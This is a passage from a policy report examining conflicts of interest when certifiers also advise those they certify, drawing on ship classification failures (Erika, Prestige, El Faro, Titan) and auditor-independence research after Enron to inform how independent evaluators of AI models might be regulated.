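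A separate Coast Guard investigation, which examined the inspections more closely, found that surveyors had missed or tolerated serious defects on other ships in the programme. It also found that the Coast Guard's own inspectors lacked the training and guidance to supervise the societies properly. After El Faro sank, inspectors found badly corroded ventilation trunks on its sister ship, El Yunque. Nobody could check El Faro's trunks because the wreck lies more than four kilometres underwater.

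Neither investigation attributed the sinking to advice from ABS. The owner's payments could have made surveyors more lenient, but a simpler explanation is that the government had handed over the work and gradually lost the ability to tell whether it was done well. A regulator that relied on an outside evaluator of AI models could make the same mistake even if the evaluator gave no advice. To avoid that, the regulator would need some staff of its own who could repeat the tests.

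### The Titan, which had no certificate

The submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 while descending to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. No society had classed it. OceanGate, which built and operated it, had argued publicly that classification would slow innovation.

OceanGate had received plenty of advice. Its director of marine operations warned about the carbon-fibre hull in 2018, and the company fired him. That year a group of specialists in crewed submersibles also urged the company to have the vessel independently assessed. After a dive in 2022, the company's sensors recorded changes in the hull, but it kept using the vessel. In its 2025 report, the Coast Guard called the deaths preventable and blamed, among other things, OceanGate's inadequate design, testing and inspection.

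OceanGate could ignore all of its critics, so the case shows the value of a certifier that can refuse, provided the law requires a certificate. The case is less useful for deciding whether the certifier should also be allowed to advise. OceanGate might have listened more closely to an adviser whose approval it needed, but it had chosen to operate in a way that required nobody's approval.

### Causes, and the ships that did not sink

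| Possible cause | Erika | Prestige | El Faro | Titan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier's own advice | RINA listed repairs in 1998; no sign that this made it lenient | Not shown; repairs may have weakened the hull | Not shown | No certifier |
| Payment by the owner | Possible, but RINA recommended action against the manager | Possible, not shown | Possible, not shown | No certifier |
| Time pressure | Hurried planning in 1998; ship sailed before measurements | Not shown for the surveys | Not shown for the surveys | Company kept diving despite warnings |
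| Limits of inspection | Strong evidence: few people entered the tanks, and nobody measured the steel in November | Plausible, disputed | Strong evidence across the programme, weaker for this ship | No independent inspection for class |
| Other main causes | Poor maintenance, poor repairs, flag state's inaction | Storm, refusal of shelter | Captain's decisions, company oversight | Design, company culture, gaps in the law |

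The near absence of advice from this table is weak evidence that advice is harmless. Investigators can measure a wreck's steel but not whether a surveyor trusted a repair too readily because a colleague had suggested it, and the surveyor may not know himself. Investigators also depend on what others choose to hand over. CPEM never received Malta's last survey report and could not establish with certainty who ultimately owned the Erika. CPEM's aim was to prevent another accident, and it expressly declined to apportion blame.

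Hindsight is a further difficulty, because after a ship sinks, every mention of rust in its file looks like a missed warning. CPEM noted that surveys and inspections since 1997 had sometimes described the Erika's condition as poor and sometimes as acceptable. Many other old tankers presumably had similar files and were scrapped without ever sinking.

Advice may also have prevented losses that investigators never heard about. On the night the Erika was breaking up, French rescuers were also dealing with the Maria K., a Maltese bulk carrier drifting towards shallow water in the Loire estuary with too little ballast. It had a higher risk score than the Erika under the port inspectors' system, 22 points to 12. The crew took on ballast through the night, and the ship was under way by morning. The incident is in the record only because it distracted the people who were following the Erika.

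The Erika's sister ships are another example. In 2000, after special surveys, the owner of one replaced 650 tonnes of steel and the owner of another scrapped the ship. Those decisions may have prevented two more spills, but CPEM listed them only because the Erika had sunk. Such a list doesn't show how often a society's advice, rather than its power to withhold a certificate, persuaded an owner to act. To find out, researchers would need the files of ships that stayed afloat, including what the society advised, what the owner did and what later inspectors found.

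## What did the reforms of IACS and the law change?

Since the early 1990s, the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the European Union have made it much harder for a shipowner to avoid a repair by changing classification societies, and have made the societies subject to inspection. They have done much less about a society that advises an owner and then certifies the ship.

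### Taking an unfinished repair to a new society

Suppose a surveyor finds corroded frames in an eighteen-year-old tanker and gives the owner until March to replace them. The owner misses the deadline and applies to another society. IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) gives the new society two working days to notify the old one, which then has two working days to send a list of overdue surveys and conditions of class, the repairs an owner must make to keep the certificate. Because the tanker is over fifteen years old, the new society can't issue even an interim certificate until the old society has cleared everything overdue, so the owner still has to satisfy the society he was trying to leave. If the ship were younger, the new society could check the repair itself, but the old one would still specify what had to be done.

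If the owner leaves in February, the new society may accept the tanker, but the ship's new papers must list the repair and its March deadline. The flag state also gets three working days to give instructions before the new society issues a certificate. If an overdue demand comes to light only after the transfer, the owner must deal with it at the first port of call or sail straight to a suitable port without trading. Otherwise, the new society must withdraw its certificate.

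Changing societies also brings a closer inspection. According to Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class*, a tanker or bulk carrier aged fifteen or more must undergo a full special or intermediate survey, whichever is due next. The ship must be docked for the survey, although an underwater examination may be enough if no docking survey is due. An owner who wants to avoid a week in the repair yard may therefore gain little by switching.

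When a ship changes societies, the old society must hand over its survey records within a month, including its latest measurements of the steel. The new society can request the same records from any society that classed the ship earlier. Such records might not have saved the Erika, because RINA's own surveyor saw the corrosion before RINA accepted the ship. RINA also wouldn't have learned from them about the structural problems in the Erika's sister ships, since the procedure covers only the records of the ship changing societies.

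The 2021 text was the eighth revision since 2009, and IACS's *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025) lists a newer version from November 2024. The procedure binds only societies that submit to audits under IACS's quality scheme. The IMO's *Guidelines for Administrations to Ensure the Adequacy of Transfer of Class-Related Matters* apply a similar rule to recognised organisations in general, and the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) makes such a rule law for the societies the EU recognises. An owner can still look for a small registry that asks few questions and authorises a society outside IACS and the EU system.

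The transfer rules also protect only demands that a surveyor has already put in writing. An owner who finds one society strict can meet its written demands, move, and hope that the next society will find fewer faults. Devanney's owner can also still ring the surveyor's boss and hint at leaving. He may even have more reason to ring early, because a demand will follow the ship once it is in writing.

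### Checking the surveyors

IACS tried to improve surveys in the early 1990s with a quality certification scheme and, for tankers and bulk carriers, an enhanced survey programme. The scheme requires each member to run a quality management system based on international standards and to follow agreed IACS procedures. The survey programme calls for a written plan before a major survey, and for closer inspection and more measurement of the steel as a ship ages.

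Both reforms were in place when RINA, an IACS member, surveyed the Erika in 1998 and 1999. French investigators still found hurried planning, too few measurements and a surveyor who was sometimes absent during the repairs. A quality audit can show that a society trains its surveyors and files their reports, but it is much less likely to reveal that a surveyor only glanced into a tank.

After the Erika, the EU relied less on the societies to check themselves. In 2002 it founded the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), and it tightened its 1994 law on classification societies. Under a 2009 regulation, the European Commission must recognise a society before an EU country can authorise it to issue certificates. The Commission reassesses each recognised society at least every two years, with EMSA's support.

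These inspectors can visit a society's branch offices and board ships in service or under construction, whatever flag the ships fly. A society must make its certificates conditional on the owner not opposing such visits, and it can't use a contract clause to keep relevant information from the Commission. METR, by comparison, sees only what Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to show it.

The regulation also gives port inspectors better information. When a society suspends a ship or accepts one from another society, it must send the details, along with any overdue surveys and repairs, to the database that EU port inspectors use within 72 hours. It must also publish most of this information, so an insurer can see that a ship has changed societies and ask the owner why.

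The Commission can fine a society for serious or repeated failures, up to 5 per cent of its average turnover from the regulated work over the previous three years. It must withdraw recognition if repeated and serious failures pose an unacceptable threat to safety or the environment. A society can also lose recognition for obstructing an assessment, or for trying to get someone else, such as an insurer, to cover its fines.

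The Commission can more credibly threaten to withdraw recognition from a small society than from a large one. If DNV lost its recognition, thousands of ships would need new certificates, and few other societies could take on the work at short notice. Fines are a penalty the Commission can realistically impose on a society of that size.

The regulation also required the recognised societies to set up an independent Quality Assessment and Certification Entity (QACE) by June 2011. QACE assesses and certifies the societies' quality systems and recommends improvements. The societies had to create and maintain the body that examines them, but the regulation requires QACE to have the governance and resources to act independently, and the Commission assesses QACE.

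IACS's own scheme used to have a more obvious weakness, because IACS employed the auditors who assessed its members, and the chairman of its council then signed the statement that a member complied. In *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification*, its 2009 commitments to the European Commission, IACS agreed to hand this work to accredited outside firms by 2011. But each society chooses its own audit firm, just as a shipowner chooses which society certifies his ship, and the firm may be no more eager than the society to lose a client. Findings by the Commission's inspectors and port inspectors are more valuable because neither the society nor the shipowner chooses those inspectors.

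### Agreeing on how thick the steel should be

The transfer rules can't help if every society has already relaxed its requirements to win orders from shipyards. IACS therefore adopted common structural rules, which set minimum requirements for the hulls of bulk carriers and double-hulled oil tankers. They apply to ships whose building contracts were signed on or after 1 April 2006. A yard that wants to save 250 tons of steel on a tanker can no longer get an IACS member to go below the minimum by threatening to take the order to another member.

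Members remain free to ask for more than the minimum. But a society that did so would risk losing yards to other societies, so competition may well pull everyone down to the common level. The societies that decide whether that level is high enough all depend on yards and owners for business. Common rules stop one society from undercutting the rest, but they don't resolve Devanney's complaint that the whole industry's standard was too low to begin with. A mistake in a shared formula would also affect far more ships than a mistake in one society's rules.

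The EU regulation requires classification societies to agree, where appropriate, to accept each other's certificates for materials and equipment, with the most demanding standard as the reference. A pump maker could then get one certificate instead of several, but not by choosing the society with the weakest standard.

### A club that might shut out rivals

When established societies agree on standards, they gain power over newcomers. According to a summary of *Antitrust* (2009), a European Commission press release, the Commission was concerned that IACS, which then had ten members, might have kept other societies from joining, from taking part in its technical working groups and from seeing the background documents to its rules. The Commission closed the case in October 2009 by making IACS's commitments binding, without deciding whether IACS had broken competition law. If IACS broke the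 commitments, the Commission could fine it up to 10 per cent of its turnover without having to prove a breach of competition law.

IACS agreed to publish its rules and the reasoning behind them, and to let any society copy them for free. It opened its working groups to societies outside the association and allowed those societies to have outside firms audit them under its quality scheme. It also replaced its membership conditions with ten published criteria. Under one, IACS is satisfied if a society has fewer than twelve ships for each of its own field surveyors, and otherwise asks how the society manages.

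IACS's existing members, who compete with applicants, still decide who gets in. Three members of IACS's council review an application, and three-quarters of the council must vote for it. A rejected society can appeal to a board whose members have no business, personal or family links to IACS or its members. If the board upholds the appeal, the council must reconsider in light of the board's findings, but it still makes the final decision within IACS.

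It can be hard to tell whether an association is keeping out a bad certifier or a competitor. IACS had good reasons to be selective, since many of the societies outside it have poor records in European ports, and its criteria take port inspection records into account. But a capable new society would also have hurt its members' business. A similar problem could arise if the few evaluators who now test frontier models wrote the standard that every new evaluator had to meet. Even a good standard might happen to require experience that only they had.

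### Do the rules forbid paid advice?

The EU regulation, as adopted in 2009, doesn't expressly forbid a society from selling advice to a shipowner it certifies. Neither do the clauses on independence and impartiality in the IMO's *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013), which took effect in January 2015.

The regulation bars shipowners, shipbuilders and others in the business from controlling a society. No single company may provide a substantial share of a society's revenue, though the regulation sets no percentage. A society with "business, personal or family links" to a ship's owner or operator may not survey that ship, and the same rule applies to individual surveyors.

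The regulation doesn't define "business links", but the phrase must mean something closer than an ordinary contract. Otherwise it would cover the contract to class the ship, and no society could work for anyone. A lawyer could argue that a large consulting contract is close enough. But DNV and Lloyd's Register openly sell both consulting and classification and remain major certifiers, which suggests that regulators haven't taken that view. The lack of an express ban still isn't blanket permission, because the regulation also requires societies to comply with ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies that has its own independence rules.

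The IMO's Code comes closer to addressing the problem. A recognised organisation and its certification staff must not be the "designer, manufacturer, supplier, installer, purchaser, owner, user or maintainer" of what they certify, or engage in any activity that may conflict with their independence of judgement. If a society's consultants designed the structure of a tanker's hull, the society would count as its designer and could not issue the statutory certificate.

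Advice that falls short of design is harder to classify. Few people would call a society's engineer the ship's designer because he suggested moving one frame, even if he later approved the change himself. The Code's general wording on conflicting activities could cover him, but in practice the society itself would probably decide whether it does. DNV's policy also leaves that decision to DNV.

IACS's guidance for its members deals mainly with ownership and control. Shipowners, builders and similar businesses should hold less than half the seats on a society's governing bodies, and the society should own less than half of any such business. Under those limits alone, a society could own 49 per cent of a shipyard and class the ships built there, but the membership criteria also call more generally for independence from interests that could undermine impartiality. The guidance also covers whether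 a society's procedures keep surveyors away from clients with whom they have business, personal or family links.

These rules mostly concern the self-interest and familiarity threats. For example, they bar a surveyor from inspecting his brother's ship and a society from depending on one customer for its income. The only firm rule against the self-review threat is the ban on certifying one's own design, supplemented by a general instruction to avoid conflicts. A government that copied the shipping rules for AI evaluators would probably stop an evaluator from building a developer's safety filter and then certifying it, but it would be much less clear whether the evaluator could suggest the filter and leave the developer's engineers to build it.

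### Suing the certifier

The French state and others sued RINA, and the French courts, including the Court of Cassation, found it liable for negligently certifying the Erika. They held it jointly and severally liable with the other defendants, so the victims could claim the full amount from any of them. ITIC, the marine insurer, puts the total damage at roughly €500 million, of which RINA paid €35.8 million to the civil claimants. In 2011 RINA settled with the international fund that compensates victims of oil spills, the ship's liability insurer and the oil company Total.

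Spain had no such success after the Prestige sank. It sued ABS in New York in May 2003, arguing that the society's negligence had contributed to the loss. ITIC's *Prestige* gives the claim as $5 billion, while *ABS not responsible for the Prestige disaster* (2010), a legal commentary, puts it at $1 billion. Spain wanted the court to recognise that a society owes coastal states a duty not to behave recklessly. In August 2010 Judge Laura Taylor Swain refused, calling this an "unwarranted expansion" of liability. She also thought such a duty would conflict with the shipowner's duty to provide a seaworthy ship, which an owner can't pass to anyone else. Spain's lawyer complained that the ruling gave societies carte blanche.

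The appeal court more cautiously left open whether such a duty exists, and decided that Spain had not proved recklessness in any case. So American law didn't quite give the societies the freedom that Spain's lawyer feared, but a coastal state would have to establish both the duty and recklessness to win.

In 2010, France also sued ABS over the Prestige. ABS claimed sovereign immunity, which protects states from foreign courts, arguing that its classification work was closely linked to its certification work for the Bahamas. A French court accepted this in 2014, an appeal court rejected it in 2017, and the case was still open in June 2024. ABS was relying on a different double role, its work for both a private owner and a government. If the first ruling had stood, a society could have claimed a state's immunity for a survey that a shipowner had paid for.

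Liability should make leniency more expensive, but the incentive may be weak. Suppose overlooking a corroded tank adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster like the Erika. If the classification society would have to pay €36 million, the expected cost is €3,600 a year, which is probably less than it earns from the ship. If it would have to pay the full €500 million, the expected cost is €50,000 a year, and keeping the ship as a client by overlooking the tank would no longer be worthwhile. These odds are invented, and a society would also lose business after a famous wreck. Still, the effect on its behaviour depends heavily on how much of the damage it expects to pay for, and courts reached opposite conclusions about RINA and ABS.

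Liability could also affect the advice a society is willing to give. If its consultants wrote to an owner about a weak tank and its surveyors then passed the ship, the letter would be useful evidence for anyone suing the society. That risk might make the surveyors stricter, but it might also lead the society to give its advice by telephone to avoid leaving a written record.

### Detentions and spills since the reforms

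The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), its annual report for 2025, allows a rough comparison between the societies that belonged to IACS in 2009 and the other organisations it lists. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors held the 2009 members responsible for 161 detentions in 68,135 inspections, or about one in 420. They held the others responsible for 141 in 6,049, or about one in 43. Some of the others work to the same IACS rules, so the gap between societies inside and outside the system is probably a little wider.

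The reforms can't account for all of the tenfold difference, because the older members attract more careful owners and probably did better than their rivals before 2009 as well. Measuring the effect of the reforms would require comparable figures for each society from before and after them.

The older members also differ a good deal from one another. In 2025 inspectors held RINA responsible for 46 faults serious enough to justify detention, across 23,909 certificates, and DNV for 10 across 53,064. One neglected ship can have many faults, and the gap is smaller when detentions are counted instead. RINA had 11 in 2,473 inspections and DNV had 8 in 6,078. The Paris MoU puts both in its top category, so a shipowner or insurer who looks only at the category would miss the difference.

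The Paris MoU reports that serious faults for which it blames classification societies remained elevated in 2025. It also sees a "measurable decline in the quality of certain ROs" (recognised organisations), though none has dropped a rating category because of it so far. The Paris MoU plans to introduce a new rating method in July 2027.

Oil spills are closer to what the public cares about, and there the improvement has been enormous. ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025*, from the tanker industry's spill-response organisation, gives these figures for spills of seven tonnes or more:

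| Period | Spills | Spills per year | Oil spilled (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 358 | 35.8 | 1,134,000 |
| 2000s | 181 | 18.1 | 196,000 |
| 2010s | 63 | 6.3 | 164,000 |
| 2020–2025 | 43 | 7.2 | 42,000 |

Spills became rarer even as the world shipped more oil by sea. The tonnage spilled is a less reliable measure of progress, because a few disasters dominate the total. One accident accounted for about 70 per cent of the oil spilled in the 2010s.

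However, the decline began well before most of these reforms. More than half of the large spills (over 700 tonnes) since 1970 happened in the 1970s. Most spills of seven tonnes or more have come from ships hitting something or running aground, which a better survey of the ballast tanks would rarely have prevented. Over the same period, double-hulled tankers, which can keep the oil in after a minor collision or grounding, replaced single-hulled ones. Port inspections became more systematic, and oil companies vetted the tankers they hired. Any of these changes could have reduced spills even if the classification societies had changed nothing.

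A better test would count only the tankers that broke up because of weak or corroded structure, and compare each society's losses with the number and age of the tankers it classed. To isolate the effect of advice, it would also need to record which owners bought advice from their certifier. The big societies kept selling advice while spills fell, so tanker shipping evidently didn't need a ban to become much safer. It might have improved faster with one, but we can't tell from the port records or spill figures, because they don't show which owners bought the advice.

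## Does selling advice make an auditor or inspector more lenient?

Accounting has better records than shipping of which clients buy advice from their certifier. Since February 2001, American public companies have had to publish what they pay their auditors for the audit and for other work. Researchers can therefore check whether auditors are more lenient with the clients who buy the most advice, but their results conflict. Experiments have produced clearer results, but they mainly test whether it matters whom an evaluator works for and who pays.

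### Finding a fault and reporting it

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defines the quality of an audit as the probability that the auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. As a formula:

quality = P(auditor finds the fault) × P(auditor reports it, having found it)

Advising a developer can change both an evaluator's chance of finding a flaw and its willingness to report it. Suppose an evaluator that has never advised an AI developer has a 50 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw in a developer's safety filter, and would report the flaw 90 per cent of the time. The public then has a 45 per cent chance of hearing about it. Another evaluator has advised the developer, so it knows the filter better and has a 70 per cent chance of finding the flaw. The public's chance of hearing about it rises to 63 per cent if this evaluator is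 just as willing to report the flaw, but falls to 42 per cent if it would report it only 60 per cent of the time.

These numbers are invented and assume that giving advice helps an evaluator find faults. The self-review threat has the opposite effect, making an evaluator less likely to find a flaw they would have been willing to report.

Simunic (1984), in *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence*, explains how knowledge gained from consulting can both make an audit quicker and give the auditor a reason to be lenient. An accounting firm that designs a company's stock-control system already knows how the system works, so its auditors need less time to check it, an effect economists call a knowledge spillover. If the firm keeps some of the saving as profit, the company becomes more valuable to it than a new client would be, so the firm has more to lose by annoying the company.

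According to Ghosh and colleagues (2009), economic theory suggests that an auditor's temptation to be lenient depends more on the client's share of the firm's total revenue than on the split between audit fees and other fees, which has had most of the public attention. By that measure, an AI evaluator with a handful of possible clients is more exposed than a large accounting firm, even if the evaluator sells no advice.

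### Enron and the ban on consulting

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Tech Policy Press gives the usual explanation, that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

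That may be true, but the fees alone don't show that consulting was to blame. Without the consulting, Andersen would still have had a $25 million audit to lose. The subject of some of the advice is more telling. An investigation by Enron's board found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on the partnerships at the centre of the scandal, which Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Andersen then audited those accounts, which is a much clearer example of the self-review threat than anything in the shipwreck investigations.

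Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the caps of 10 or 15 per cent that other fields use would not have limited them. But Enron mattered far more to Andersen's Houston office, and to the partner who ran the audit, than to the firm as a whole. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, after its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and the firm closed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save it. The firm had a strong reason to protect its reputation, but that wasn't enough to make the people on this audit do so.

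American regulators were already worried about consulting when, in November 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, barred auditors from some kinds of work, such as keeping a client's books, and ordered companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. The SEC had relied on data suggesting that only about a quarter of audit clients bought other services from their auditors. *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a sample of the first disclosures in which more than 95 per cent of companies did, and these services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor. Sprint, a telephone company, for example, paid Ernst & Young $2.5 million for its audit and $63.8 million for other work, including $12 million for a financial information system, according to Stanford GSB (2001).

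After Enron, Congress went further. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from selling certain services to a public company it audits. These include designing the company's financial systems, keeping its books, valuing its assets, running its internal audit, acting as its management and providing it with legal services. The firm may still give tax advice if the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, approves it in advance. It may also sell any of the banned services to companies it doesn't audit.

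Most of the banned services would have auditors checking their own firm's work, so the law mainly addresses self-review. It still lets companies pay their own auditors for the audit. A researcher interviewed for Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners?* complained that the ban punished the majority of firms for the failings of a few, and said the data didn't clearly show that heavy consulting was associated with bad audits.

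### What the fee records show

Nobody outside an audit can see how many faults the auditor found and kept quiet about, so researchers have to judge audit quality by indirect signs. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers still have little agreement on what audit quality means. Studies of the same question can reach different answers because they look at different signs.

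Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, looked for companies that had made flattering but legal accounting choices to reach a profit target. They used the first disclosures of auditors' fees, from 3,074 companies outside the financial sector. If analysts expect a company to earn 50 cents a share and it has earned 49, a tolerant auditor might let it count a sale a few days early to reach the forecast. Companies that paid high non-audit fees were less likely to miss the forecast by a cent, and more likely to match it or beat it by a cent. A typical company was 8 per cent more likely to meet or just beat the forecast if the non-audit share of its fees was in the highest quarter of the sample rather than the lowest.

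The second sign was accruals, the gap between a company's profit and the cash its operations bring in. Every company has some, because customers pay late and machines wear out. Researchers estimate the normal amount for the industry and treat the rest as discretionary, meaning managers probably chose it. Companies that bought more non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals.

In a third test, companies that bought a lot of advice were no more likely than others to report a small rise in profit over the previous year. Karen Nelson, one of the researchers, thought this was because investors at the time cared mostly about analysts' forecasts. But according to Stanford GSB, an earlier version of the study, with more than 4,000 companies, did find a link between buying advice and small rises in profit. At least one of the results therefore changed with the details of the analysis.

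Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, also got different results on accruals from Frankel and colleagues when they adjusted for company performance. A company that is doing unusually well or badly can have unusual accruals without anyone bending the rules, and it may also buy more consulting. They found no statistically significant link between fees and meeting forecasts, and concluded that there was no systematic evidence that auditors gave up their independence when clients bought more services.

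Both studies examined what companies reported, which is only indirect evidence of what auditors decided. A going-concern opinion is more direct evidence because the auditor writes it. It warns readers that the company may not survive the next year, and managers usually hate it. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between non-audit fees and an auditor's willingness to give this warning. Geiger and Rama (2003), in *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, found none among manufacturers in financial trouble.

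DeFond and colleagues think auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than they valued the fees. This is plausible for going-concern opinions, because investors can sue the auditor if a company fails without a warning. An AI evaluator that passes a weak safeguard probably faces less legal risk at present, so the result may not apply to AI evaluation.

It doesn't hold everywhere in accounting either. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors who earned larger non-audit fees gave fewer going-concern warnings to distressed clients. The auditors may have been lenient, or they may have known their clients well enough to avoid some false alarms. Counting warnings can't distinguish between these explanations.

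A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is better evidence that something got past the auditor. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared American companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that didn't. They had an advantage over most other researchers, because they obtained fees for each type of service:

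| Service bought from the auditor | Link with restatements | After Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Designing financial information systems | No significant link | Banned |
| Internal audit | No significant link | Banned |
| Tax advice | Fewer restatements | Allowed with approval |
| Unspecified services | Some link with more restatements | Depends on the service |

Congress had banned two services that Kinney and colleagues couldn't connect with bad accounts, and allowed tax advice, which was associated with better accounts. The researchers considered the tax result consistent with a net benefit from buying tax advice from the auditor. A tax adviser examines a company's transactions in detail and may notice errors that the audit team would have missed, which is the knowledge spillover that Simunic described. But the significant results came mainly from the larger companies, and a company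 that is careful with its taxes may also be careful with its accounts.

Aobdia compared several of these indirect signs with the findings of the inspectors who have checked American audit firms since Sarbanes-Oxley, using 3,997 yearly observations of companies. Restatements and discretionary accruals both helped predict which audits the inspectors would fault. A restatement raised the probability of a finding by 11 per cent. This signal is useful but weak, so a study that relies on it could easily miss a modest amount of leniency.

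More recent work partly supports the ban. *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, by Biswas, Griffin and Lont, used both going-concern opinions and restatements, with a method meant to reduce measurement error. It found that higher non-audit fees went with fewer going-concern opinions around the time Sarbanes-Oxley passed, and that restatements were also higher then. The later trends are consistent with better audits. But Sarbanes-Oxley also created the inspectors, who could fine audit firms, and Andersen had just collapsed. These events might have made auditors stricter after 2002 even if they had still been allowed to sell their clients computer systems.

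### Companies that buy advice are different

All these studies compare companies that chose to buy a lot of advice with companies that chose not to. *Auditee Incentives for Auditor Independence* points out that a company has its own reasons to limit what it buys from its auditor. If outsiders think that consulting has compromised the auditor, they trust the audit less, and it is worth less to the company.

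Suppose one company has thousands of small shareholders who don't trust its managers. Its directors want a credible audit, so they don't buy consulting from their auditor. A second company belongs mostly to the family that runs it. The family already knows how the business is doing and buys consulting from its auditor. If the second company's accounts turn out worse, the reason may be that its directors are careless about many things, not that they bought consulting from the auditor.

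The bias can also make buying advice look harmless, or even helpful, when it isn't, because a prosperous company can afford more consultants and has less reason to manipulate its accounts. Researchers can adjust for a company's size, profits and debts, but not easily for how conscientious its directors are, which probably affects both what it buys and what it reports.

Fee records also leave out the consulting work that an auditor hopes to win later. *Client Consulting Opportunities and the Reemergence of Big 4 Consulting Practices* reports that, since the ban, large accounting firms and their clients have often had to choose between an audit relationship and a consulting one. A former partner confirmed that firms discuss this choice and that some clients would rather keep the firm as a consultant. A firm might therefore go easy on an audit client in the hope of replacing the audit with a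 bigger consulting contract, even if it had sold that client no advice so far. An AI evaluator barred from coaching its current clients could be similarly tempted by the prospect of coaching them later.

This evidence is too mixed to be confident that the effect exists, or how large it is. Tech Policy Press overstates the research on financial auditing when it writes that it shows such incentives "systematically bias findings toward management-friendly outcomes." Some studies found this bias, some found none, and one found that a common kind of advice was associated with fewer mistakes.

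Nelson's preferred remedy in 2001 was to publish the fees, which might let investors judge for themselves. But in the early version of the Frankel study, shares in the quarter of companies with the highest non-audit fees fell by only 0.4 per cent on the day of disclosure. Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando note that research on disclosure before Sarbanes-Oxley found little evidence that markets valued the information. Investors may have thought the advice was harmless, or they may not have known how much less to trust an audit because of it.

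### Judging fairly after taking a side

Experiments avoid self-selection because the researcher assigns the roles. They can also test whether biased judges know they are biased. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call moral seduction.

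*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) first reports an experiment with 139 professional auditors at a Big Four accounting firm. Each auditor judged five accounting questions that the rules did not clearly answer. The researchers told half of them to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half to imagine that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 per cent of the time, and the second group 21 per cent.

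Imagining a different employer made some of the auditors more lenient, even though no money depended on their answers and no client would read them. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Andersen and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". When the researchers asked for the right accounting figures, the answers also leaned towards the company, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

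The second experiment comes closer to coaching followed by certification. Its 112 participants, mostly in their twenties, worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers told their clients what they thought of the clients' valuations, then privately gave the researchers their own estimate of the company's value. The researchers had asked them to be as impartial as they could, and paid an extra $3 to any adviser whose private estimate came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure.

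The experts valued the company at $14 million. In private, the sellers' advisers valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew their role had affected their estimates, but they badly underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. The gap between the two sides was nearly $8 million.

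Moore and colleagues also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a flat $9, some were paid according to how well their client did, and some received a small fee plus whatever future business the client chose to give them. Pay made no significant difference to the private estimates, and even advisers on a flat fee favoured their clients. But with only about nine advisers for each combination of pay and side, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

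The hope of future business did change the advice. Only 17 per cent of the advisers hoping for more work endorsed their client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of those in the other two groups. The rest of the advisers hoping for more work suggested changes, and about two-thirds of their suggestions pushed the valuation further in the client's favour. They may have wanted to look useful, as a consultant hoping for another contract might.

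A third experiment, with another 112 people, varied how well the advisers knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes chatting with them about their home towns and hobbies. The sellers' advisers again gave higher private estimates than the buyers' advisers, $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and the chat made no significant difference. Advisers who never met their clients seemed less biased than the rest, but that difference could have been due to chance. A few minutes of conversation is also very different from a year in the same office, so we can learn little from this experiment about the familiarity threat to an embedded evaluator.

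The advisers were also overconfident. More than half bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only a quarter were right. An evaluator's sincere assurance that it has set aside its earlier role is therefore weak evidence that it has done so.

How far these results apply to an AI evaluator depends on its aim as a coach. The advisers in the experiments were helping one side in a negotiation, and a higher price was good for the seller whether or not the company was worth it. An evaluator that helps a developer build a safety filter wants the filter to work, so although it may become attached to its own design, it also has a reason to look for flaws. The experiments also measured one drawback of the double role but not its main benefit, which is that giving advice can teach an evaluator things that improve its later judgement. Advisers got the same packet of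 information as everyone else, so they had nothing extra to learn from advising.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that better incentives can greatly reduce inspectors' bias, at least when the inspectors are measuring something definite. One might expect incentives to have little effect if bias is mostly unconscious.

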